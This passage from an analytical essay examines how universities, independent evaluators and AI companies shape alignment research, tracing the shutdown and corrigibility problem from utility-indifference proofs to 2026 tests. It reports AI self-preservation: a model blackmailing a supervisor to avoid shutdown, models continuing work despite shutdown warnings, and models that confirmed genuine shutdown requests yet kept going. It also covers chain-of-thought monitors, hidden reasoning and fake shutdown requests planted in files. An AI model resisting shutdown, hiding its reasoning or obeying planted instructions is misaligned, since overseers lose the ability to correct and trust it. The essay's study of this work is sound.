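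Although Anthropic controlled the evidence, METR could still reach its own verdict. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research, but wrote in the private version that it might be. METR could point out this difference only because it had read both versions.

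The terms of such assessments vary a good deal, even within a single company.

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | Company's control over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR, pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | The companies' internal use of AI agents | No important redactions except where the report says so |
| METR, review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing |
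| METR, acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | About 11 weeks of internal data, with interviews | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI's training and safeguards, agreed November 2026 | Selected models, training records and staff, over four months | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The second comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their terms let Anthropic block publication altogether, yet they made only minor changes in response to its comments. They had seen only one document. METR's later team saw much more material that Anthropic wanted to keep secret, so it learned more but could show readers a smaller share of its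 findings.

Companies can also influence which questions outside evaluators study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI planned to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run. METR would choose its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may tell its readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

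These restrictions are more specific than anything on record about Oxford and FHI's research. But METR can refuse an engagement and spend its donors' money on something else. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. This protects METR's income if a company dislikes its conclusions, but not its access, which the company could decline to renew.

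### Research that needs a company's models

Company researchers can study models before release and examine copies saved at different stages of training. They can also train several versions of a model that differ in one respect, which at the largest scale costs far more than a university could spend. The grant for CHAI's computing cluster was tiny compared with what the leading companies spend on computing.

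Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how training affects people's ability to oversee a model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A human or another AI system can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour, but only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Wang and colleagues found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text.

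This result matters to anyone planning to rely on written reasoning as a safeguard. If silent reasoning improves with pretraining, developers may find it hard to prevent by adjusting only the later stages of training. To test this on the most capable models, researchers need copies from before and after each stage, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

OpenAI's researchers had already developed ways to measure the problem. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes three kinds of test, one of which changes something in the model's situation and checks whether the written reasoning reveals the effect. A tester might add a hint to a question, for instance, and see whether a model that used the hint admits it. The researchers score a monitor with a measure called g-mean², which multiplies two success rates:

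g-mean² = share of real cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the real cases and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that always raises the alarm scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. The paper reports that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, and that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers.

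Outsiders can do some of this work. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the code for computing the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot traced how OLMo-3, whose developers have published its intermediate versions, learns to follow hints and conceal them over the stages of its training. Dhoot did this on a fellowship, without working for an AI company, so a university researcher could have studied the question too. The findings may not hold for much more capable models.

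Company researchers also choose which internal results outsiders see. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers could publish, and found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. Companies sometimes invite outside checks. After OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised some models for what they wrote in their chains of thought, Redwood Research examined its investigation. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised, though it relied on OpenAI to produce that evidence.

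### Who approves a company's papers

Researchers on a company team may be unable to publish what they find. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made its internal review of papers much stricter. According to the report, the company could delay generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months, and it stopped a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile move. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers on security flaws, and DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

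Such a rule probably delays mostly papers about making AI more capable or efficient, because competitors would most like to read those. Alignment research may therefore be easier to publish. The ChatGPT paper is more worrying, because finding weaknesses in AI systems is safety research, and the reported objection concerned the company's public image. A university might also worry about its reputation, but it would have no competing product to protect.

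Miles Brundage worked at FHI before joining OpenAI, where he advised on preparing for very advanced AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that some limits on publication are reasonable in industry, and that he had helped write OpenAI's policies, but that the constraints had become too much for him. His account is good evidence because he wrote it as he left, knew the rules from the inside, and was not attacking the company. He wanted to write about subjects on which anything from OpenAI would attract a lot of attention, so he had less freedom as the company became better known.

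The economist Tom Cunningham had a similar complaint. WIRED reported in December 2025 that he had left OpenAI's economic research team because he thought it was moving from analysis towards advocacy. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. Cunningham now works at METR, which doesn't sell the products he studies but can't give him access to OpenAI's data.

Publication review at AI companies resembles MIRI's secrecy only superficially. MIRI's researchers helped to choose their policy and had no product to sell, whereas a company's lawyers and executives can overrule a researcher who wants to publish. The review may still do little harm to most alignment work. Companies have published some unwelcome findings, such as OpenAI's research on silent reasoning, but outsiders cannot know how many others they have withheld.

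### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years, and no university centre could have offered anything comparable.

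Less than a year later, both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote in May 2024 that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that this had made its research harder and harder. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups so that safety would be part of all its work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

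Leike's complaint comes closer than anything from FHI's former staff to showing that an employer held back alignment research. Within days of leaving, he named a resource that OpenAI had publicly promised, computing power, and a team that needed it. He did not name an experiment that the shortage prevented, which would have made the evidence stronger. The shortage may also have had an ordinary cause, since almost every team at OpenAI wanted more computing power at the time. But a team that competes with a popular product for the same chips is likely to lose whenever the company is in a hurry.

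OpenAI continued alignment research after disbanding the team, including later work on monitoring. Leike moved to Anthropic to lead similar research, which gave him access to another company's models almost immediately. FHI's remaining staff, whose contracts ended the same spring, had no equivalent place to go in Oxford's philosophy faculty.

### The resignations of 2026

Two departures in the autumn of 2026 drew much more public attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026), reported his resignation and the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.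 He shared some of Coxon's fears but continued to lead research at the company.

By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. The reply is about as general as Oxford's statement on closing FHI, and outsiders can check little in either.

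Both resignations are serious evidence of how safety staff viewed their employers, but weaker evidence that the companies restricted alignment research, since people can be free to study a danger and still conclude that their employer is making it worse. Coxon objected to the companies' conduct and Robinson to a culture, and the public reports of their departures don't identify a research question that either of them had to drop.

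### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the general case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice would have been much harder to follow ten years earlier, when there were few other places to do safety work. By late 2026 METR had tens of millions of dollars in new funding commitments, and governments were paying for alignment research at universities and non-profits.

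The main argument for staying at a company is access. An employee can inspect a training run as it happens, question the engineer responsible and sometimes get a safeguard changed before release. Apollo's six assessors, by contrast, were due to spend four months at OpenAI and then leave. If everyone who worried about safety resigned, the companies might replace them with people who worried less. Someone who leaves can criticise the company more freely but may no longer know what it is doing.

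Better outside access weakens this argument. Anthropic describes METR's new arrangement as "employee-like", and if such arrangements became permanent, a researcher could examine a company's models without taking a salary or shares from it. But Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's version well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September, and some of OpenAI's former safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. A company can also end an outsider's access more easily than it can hide a problem from all of its own staff.

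Whether to stay at a company should depend partly on the research. Someone who wants to know how a particular stage of training changes the most advanced models has a strong reason to stay, because few other employers could make the experiment possible. A theorist gains much less from being at a company, and a researcher who wants to compare companies or argue for regulating them has good reason to leave. Staff who stay also help make the company's products more useful and reassure its customers, which may speed up the development these staff fear. For example, Leike's earlier work on training models on people's judgements of their answers began as alignment research and also helped make chatbots popular.

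The table sets these constraints beside those on the university centres.

| Channel | University-based centre | Independent organisation | Company team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The host approves posts, sets pay and places its staff on panels. Contracts are often short. | The organisation chooses its own staff and pay, but companies can outbid it. | Pay is high and engineers are available. Executives can disband the team. |
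| Publication norms | Staff are largely free to publish, but panels and future employers favour recognised journals. | Staff can publish in any form or keep results private. Companies can redact evidence they supplied. | The company reviews papers and can delay or stop them. |
| Administration | Central offices handle contracts, grants and purchases, sometimes slowly. | The organisation runs its own office but must negotiate access to unreleased models. | The company provides models and computing power, for which the team competes with products. |
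| Funding terms | Donors may restrict grants, and the host can refuse them. | A few donors often supply most of the money. METR takes none from AI companies. | The company pays from revenue and investment, and can change its priorities at any time. |

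## How different settings treated the problem of making an AI accept shutdown

Universities, independent organisations and companies have mostly worked on different questions about AI, so it is hard to tell how much each setting influenced the answers. The shutdown problem is an exception, because researchers in all three have worked on it since 2010. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it usually cannot achieve the goal afterwards. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system can have this reason without a survival instinct if it is capable enough to recognise the off switch as an obstacle.

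If hosts strongly influenced alignment research, papers on this problem should differ between hosts in ways that the authors' training, their collaborators and the date do not explain.

### Compensation for being blown up

FHI published the earliest of these papers, *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, watched by a guard ready to set off explosives. The guard is poor protection, because a clever AI would take control of the detonator before misbehaving. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's goals so that it would not care whether the explosives went off.

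Suppose the explosion depends on a random event, such as a quantum measurement. The AI has a utility function, u, which gives each outcome a number for how much the AI values it. For outcomes in which the explosives go off, Armstrong replaces u with:

v = u − U(explosion) + U(no explosion)

The two U terms are the average utilities the AI expects with and without an explosion, given everything that has happened so far. If it expects 5 units with an explosion and 100 without, the adjusted average for an explosion is 5 − 5 + 100 = 100. The AI then gains nothing by changing the odds of an explosion, so it has no reason to spend effort on disabling the explosives. For this to work, the programmers must be able to modify the AI's goals, but they do not have to understand them.

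Armstrong acknowledged that the formula could require the AI to divide zero by zero if it worked out that an explosion was certain. He thought that an AI which rewrote itself would probably keep the adjustment, but conceded that the AI might undermine it in other ways, such as by placing more value on defection in situations the adjustment did not cover.

FHI published Armstrong's five-page paper as a technical report. According to Sandberg, FHI hired Armstrong in 2011, so he may have written the paper before Oxford employed him to study AI safety. The philosophy faculty probably had little influence on the content, but FHI's freedom to issue its own reports gave him a way to publish the idea.

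### Where indifference fails

Armstrong next worked on the problem with three researchers from MIRI. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, used the word "corrigible" for an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They studied a simple case, an AI with a shutdown button, and set five conditions for its goals:

1. The AI shuts down when someone presses the button.
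2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues proved that if an AI gets a fixed reward for shutting down on command, too small a reward gives it a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. Too large a reward gives it a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Armstrong's compensation avoids both problems because it always matches what the AI would have expected if nobody had pressed the button.

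Suppose the AI expects 100 units from its normal work, and deceiving its programmers about the button would take effort worth 1 unit. If it deceived them, it would expect 99 whether or not anybody pressed the button, because the compensation makes up for what it loses from a press. Without the deception it expects 100 either way, so it doesn't deceive them.

The fourth condition fails for the same reason. Suppose the AI is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the button would leave it with 99 units instead of 100. It chooses the 100 and doesn't make the machines obey. It would do the same however small the loss, and however bad the consequences if the machines carried on.

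Compensation can also give the AI a reason to get itself shut down when it is unlucky, which violates the third condition. If the AI gets 10 units when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the AI could build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the compensation for a press would rise to 10, and the AI would expect 10 however the coin landed. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve this. They were less hopeful about the construction machinery, and called the whole problem "wide-open".

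They also doubted two other approaches. Penalties for deception would leave the AI searching for tricks that the programmers' definition of deception had missed. Making the AI uncertain about its goal would not help if the programmers had wrongly specified how it should resolve the uncertainty. For example, an AI meant to maximise people's internal satisfaction might investigate what produces it, conclude that drugs do, and resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

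MIRI supported this research, and MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced that a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI, a large AI conference, had accepted it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) used indifference again, this time to stop an AI from manipulating the people teaching it values. Armstrong wrote that paper alone and gave only his Oxford address. He therefore developed the idea both with MIRI and on his own, and neither employer seems to have changed it much.

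### Interruptions while a machine is learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) moved the problem to reinforcement learning. It describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, ignoring travel time, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it fetched the boxes.

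Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it updates its estimate of an action's value. Two standard methods move the estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

When a person forces the robot to stop, the learning algorithm Sarsa treats the forced stop as the robot's next action and lowers its value estimate for whatever led to it. Q-learning bases its update on the best available action instead, so in the long run interruptions do not distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and that Sarsa becomes so if its update is changed slightly to use the action the robot would have chosen for itself.

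The guarantee requires the button to fail sometimes early in training, so that the robot can explore enough to learn the task. The chance that the button works can approach certainty only as learning goes on. The proofs also assume that the designers have specified the right rewards, and Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every learning method could be adapted. But they extended the result to an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and offered this as a counter-example to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown.

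This paper is difficult to assign to any one setting. Laurent Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, while Armstrong listed both Oxford and MIRI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) called him a research associate. The two presented it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Pickles publicised the work on Oxford's website in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, which gave Armstrong's title as the Alexander Tamas Fellow. A few years before the freeze on FHI's hiring, the university was willing to advertise the institute's alignment research and its partnership with a company.

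### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the machine uncertain about its goal, an approach that Soares and colleagues had doubted. The game is a very short version of CHAI's assistance game, with a robot and a person who can switch it off. The paper appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017. All four authors were at Berkeley, and one, Pieter Abbeel, was also at OpenAI.

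The robot is considering an action whose utility to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average over its beliefs, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, by proposing the action and letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

A person who judges correctly will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative. Deferring therefore produces U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, so it is worth E[max(U, 0)]. In every possible case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as the average of either:

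E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring is never worse than the robot's other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm. For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Result if U = +10 | Result if U = −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
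| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The robot estimates that the action is probably good, but it still gains 4 units by leaving its off switch alone. The person's decision gives it free information, which a rational agent never has a reason to refuse.

The result depends heavily on the person's judgement. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, however much is at stake. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e reaches 0.4. The robot should defer only if she would make fewer mistakes than it would by acting at once. If it were 99% sure the action was good, a 2% error rate would give it a reason to disable the switch.

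Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, and reached a similar conclusion. They accept that deference is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. Designers could make a robot defer more by keeping it artificially uncertain, but this would make it less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

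The Berkeley researchers cited the MIRI paper, but their game does not fully answer its objection. The robot defers because it treats a press of the switch as evidence that its action is harmful. If its designers gave it a wrong model of how people's behaviour reveals their wishes, it may instead treat the press as the person's mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of such modelling errors to later research. They also noted that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

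The off-switch game was easy for other researchers to take up. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rebuilds it using the standard theory of games in which players lack information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises that version as artificial and proposes another, in which people have limited rationality and cannot always compare two outcomes.

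### Preferences with gaps

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at GPI, proved three theorems about a wider class of agents than Soares and colleagues had considered. Under fairly weak assumptions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. Agents that discriminate well enough between outcomes to be useful will usually have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later.

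The second theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either outcome would make it prefer that one. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts before shutdown, which may come early or late. There are 36 ways to pair an early-shutdown outcome with a late one, and the agent can be indifferent about at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference that could lead it to interfere with the shutdown button.

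Thornley's solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Similarly, Thornley wants an agent to have preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time but none between outcomes with different shutdown times. One example is a badly misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips and can spend resources worth one paperclip on making an early shutdown less likely.

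| Agent's choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either time. The proof covers only situations in which resisting requires the agent to give something up, which Thornley expects to be the usual case.

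Critics worry that a trader could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences by selling it something it could have had for free, and that the agent would complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but engineers only need it to be possible. Thornley also focuses on shutdown and leaves aside other parts of corrigibility, including the requirement that an agent keep its successors obedient, which Armstrong's method failed to meet.

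To train such an agent, Thornley would prevent it from remembering its earlier choices and reduce its reward when it repeatedly chose the same shutdown time, so that it learned to choose between the times at random. Thornley and several co-authors tried this on simple reinforcement learning agents and reported that it worked well. Thornley was describing these experiments by May 2025, before GPI closed, so working at a philosophy institute had not confined the project to theory, though experiments on simple agents are cheap and do not need a team of engineers.

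Thornley released the paper containing the theorems as a GPI working paper before it appeared in *Philosophical Studies*. In the introduction, he concedes that the shutdown problem is "not so much a philosophical problem as it is an engineering problem", then explains at some length why decision theorists should study it. A paper for a computer science conference would not have needed this explanation. Thornley also published the proposed solution less formally, in a contest entry and a forum post, *The Shutdown Problem*.

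David Thorstad, who also wrote about AI risk at GPI, is much less convinced that the problem is hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the theorems do not show that people would struggle to switch off an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An AI might likewise prefer to keep working in general and still prefer to stop on request. Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions make AI systems perform considerably worse, which may not be justified if the danger is small.

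Computer scientists have continued to look for a solution without this drawback. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) says that researchers had made little progress on useful, corrigible goals in the ten years after MIRI's *Corrigibility*. It describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one without reducing performance. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted *Corrigibility Transformation* in 2026, eleven years after *Corrigibility* appeared at a workshop.

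### Tests on real models

The early papers had to rely on assumptions about how a capable AI would behave. By 2025, language models could use computers and carry out long tasks, so researchers could interrupt them and see what happened.

Thorstad reviews several of these tests. In one that Anthropic reported, a model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent non-profit, warned models partway through a series of maths problems that continuing would trigger their shutdown. The most capable models usually found a way to keep solving problems. Telling models to allow shutdown usually reduced this behaviour greatly, but not in every model.

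Researchers at Google DeepMind then showed that clearer instructions on how to comply removed the resistance in the models they tried. They concluded that the models had been confused about what to do, a more reassuring explanation than the one Schlatter and colleagues favoured. The two groups' employers may not account for this difference. A company benefits from the more reassuring explanation, but the DeepMind team ran an additional experiment rather than just reinterpreting the old one, and Anthropic published a far more embarrassing finding about its own model. Thorstad adds that the maths test involved a single task in which continuing to work harmed nobody.

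*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of situations. It inserted shutdown requests into records of programming tasks, including real conversations with developers, and let models check whether each request carried a trusted operator's digital signature. The models usually complied, but none did so in every situation. Some confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on, often with the stated aim of finishing the task.

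Most models ignored genuine requests more often without the signature check. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake requests in files that the models read while working. The models that best obeyed genuine requests were generally the easiest to stop with fake ones. The example of the toddler in the self-driving car raises the same problem, because a machine that stops for anybody is not safe either. The formal papers mostly avoid this problem by assuming that whoever presses the button has the right to do so.

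Thornley, now at the National University of Singapore, co-wrote *ShutdownMod* with researchers from the University of Washington, Imperial College London, a training programme for AI safety researchers called MATS, and a group called SEAR. They needed access to the models but did not have to retrain them, so they could do this work without being employed by an AI company.

### Host, discipline, date and co-authors

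The main papers differ considerably in method and audience.

| Paper | Authors' settings | Where it appeared | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 2010 | FHI | FHI technical report | Mathematics of utility functions |
| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | MIRI and FHI | Workshop at an AI conference | Mathematics of utility functions |
| Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 | Google DeepMind, FHI and MIRI | AI conference | Proofs about learning algorithms |
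| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Berkeley, with one author also at OpenAI | AI conference | Game theory |
| Thornley, 2024 | GPI | Philosophy journal | Decision theory |
| Biyani and colleagues, 2026 | Universities, MATS and SEAR | Preprint | Tests of language models |

Armstrong's papers come closest here to a controlled comparison. Oxford's philosophy faculty employed him throughout, but he analysed abstract utility functions with MIRI's researchers in 2015 and standard learning algorithms with a DeepMind scientist in 2016. Since his host stayed the same, his co-authors explain the change in method much better than his host does. But the comparison covers only one researcher, whom Oxford had already hired, so it provides no evidence about the people Oxford turned away.

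The host explains more about Thornley's paper. GPI expected its staff to write for leading journals, and Thornley presented an engineering problem in a form that philosophers could recognise and judge. The axioms and theorems may also reflect Thornley's training as a philosopher, which did not depend on GPI. But GPI belonged to a philosophy faculty and mostly hired philosophers and economists, so the host helped determine which discipline would study the problem. Berkeley's computer science department had a similar influence on the off-switch game. Open Philanthropy funded both GPI and the Berkeley research, so the funder is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

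The researchers' methods vary with their employers much more than their conclusions do. Thornley and Thorstad both worked on AI risk at GPI and disagree about whether the shutdown problem is hard. Armstrong, an Oxford employee, joined MIRI in doubting proposals to make machines uncertain of their goals, an approach the Berkeley group then tried. None of these papers suggests that a host preferred one answer to another.

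Timing explains the largest change, from proofs to tests of real systems. Nobody at Oxford, MIRI or Berkeley could have run the 2026 experiments in 2010, whatever their host allowed, because capable models did not yet exist. Once they did, companies, universities and independent groups all began testing them within about two years.

The shutdown problem may make hosts look less important than they are, because researchers can make progress on it with very little money or equipment. A question that required training many large models would have been a harder test of what Oxford allowed. Thornley's method may eventually raise such a question, because researchers would need a company's cooperation to train the most capable models differently and test whether the method works on them.

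## What publication counts and surveys of researchers show

A few dozen people wrote the main papers on shutdown, and most of the evidence about host institutions comes from a handful of centres. Publication counts and surveys cover far more researchers, so they can help show whether the same pressures exist across the field. But they contain much less detail about any one person, and none of the counts below groups papers by the rules of their authors' universities.

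### Safety papers at the main conferences

In 2026 a group of researchers posted *How much of ML research is about AI safety* on LessWrong. They used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classified 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

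*Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers from an overlapping set of conferences and found nearly the same trend. It put safety's share at 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, compared with 1.5%, 4.2% and 6.1% in the LessWrong figures. The agreement is reassuring because the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is vague. *Whose Safety?* also found that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at mainstream venues and very few at the three AI ethics venues it covered.

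Safety research has therefore become much easier to recognise as academic work, at least for computer scientists. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". FHI's researchers once wrote conference papers partly to convince sceptics that the subject contained real science. By 2026, about one in 12 accepted papers was on safety.

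Most of this growth came from outside the specialist organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder that the LessWrong researchers tracked. In 2026, only 150 of 954 were, or about 16%. The researchers estimate that they missed around a tenth of organisational affiliations, but correcting for that would not change the share much. The hosts of specialist centres can therefore have directly affected only a small part of the safety research these conferences now publish.

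The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition that includes security and related concerns. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a classifier trained on this definition and found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. In ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, eight of the top ten organizations are universities or public institutes. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, while Google has 363. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the top ten companies, and the tenth company has 76 articles.

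Universities in general clearly do not prevent their staff from working on safety. But a definition this broad covers much work that FHI would not have considered relevant. Oxford was among the ten leading producers of highly cited safety articles up to 2023, and ETO's figures do not show how many of these came from FHI.

### Topics at companies and conferences

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for subjects that companies were neglecting. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to one category after reading its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

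The table compares their results with the LessWrong count. I matched the categories myself, and only approximately. Some of the conference papers are by company researchers.

| Topic | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback, including ways to supervise very capable models | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness | 13% | 13%, or 25% with attempts to break safeguards |
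| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0% | 2% |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study | 1% | 0.2% |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0% | 0.4% |

Companies have a commercial reason to study human feedback, since it makes chatbots more useful as well as safer. Delaney and colleagues also considered whether research would improve a company's reputation or help it comply with regulation. They expected research on deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design to remain neglected because companies had little incentive to pursue it.

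Research on deliberately misaligned models and on control is almost as rare in the conference papers as in the company papers, even though academics don't sell chatbots. Some gaps that look like the result of corporate incentives may therefore reflect how new a subject was, or where its researchers preferred to publish. The company and conference papers differ more in how often they cover tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies need such tests before releasing a model, and independent evaluators such as METR often publish theirs as reports rather than conference papers.

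### Direct comparisons of companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities, including Berkeley. It began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed these to 1,178 on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight topics.

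Of the safety papers, 795 had a university author and 383 had a company author, and a few may be counted in both groups. When Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper in proportion to how many authors each institution had, safety made up about one in eight university papers and one in six company papers. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities gave much more attention to ethics and bias.

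The universities and the companies both wrote little about some of the harms that AI products may cause once in use. Papers on a set of these subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, made up 6% of the universities' output and 4% of the companies'. After adjustment, the universities had published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies eight, although the universities published only 2.3 times as many papers overall.

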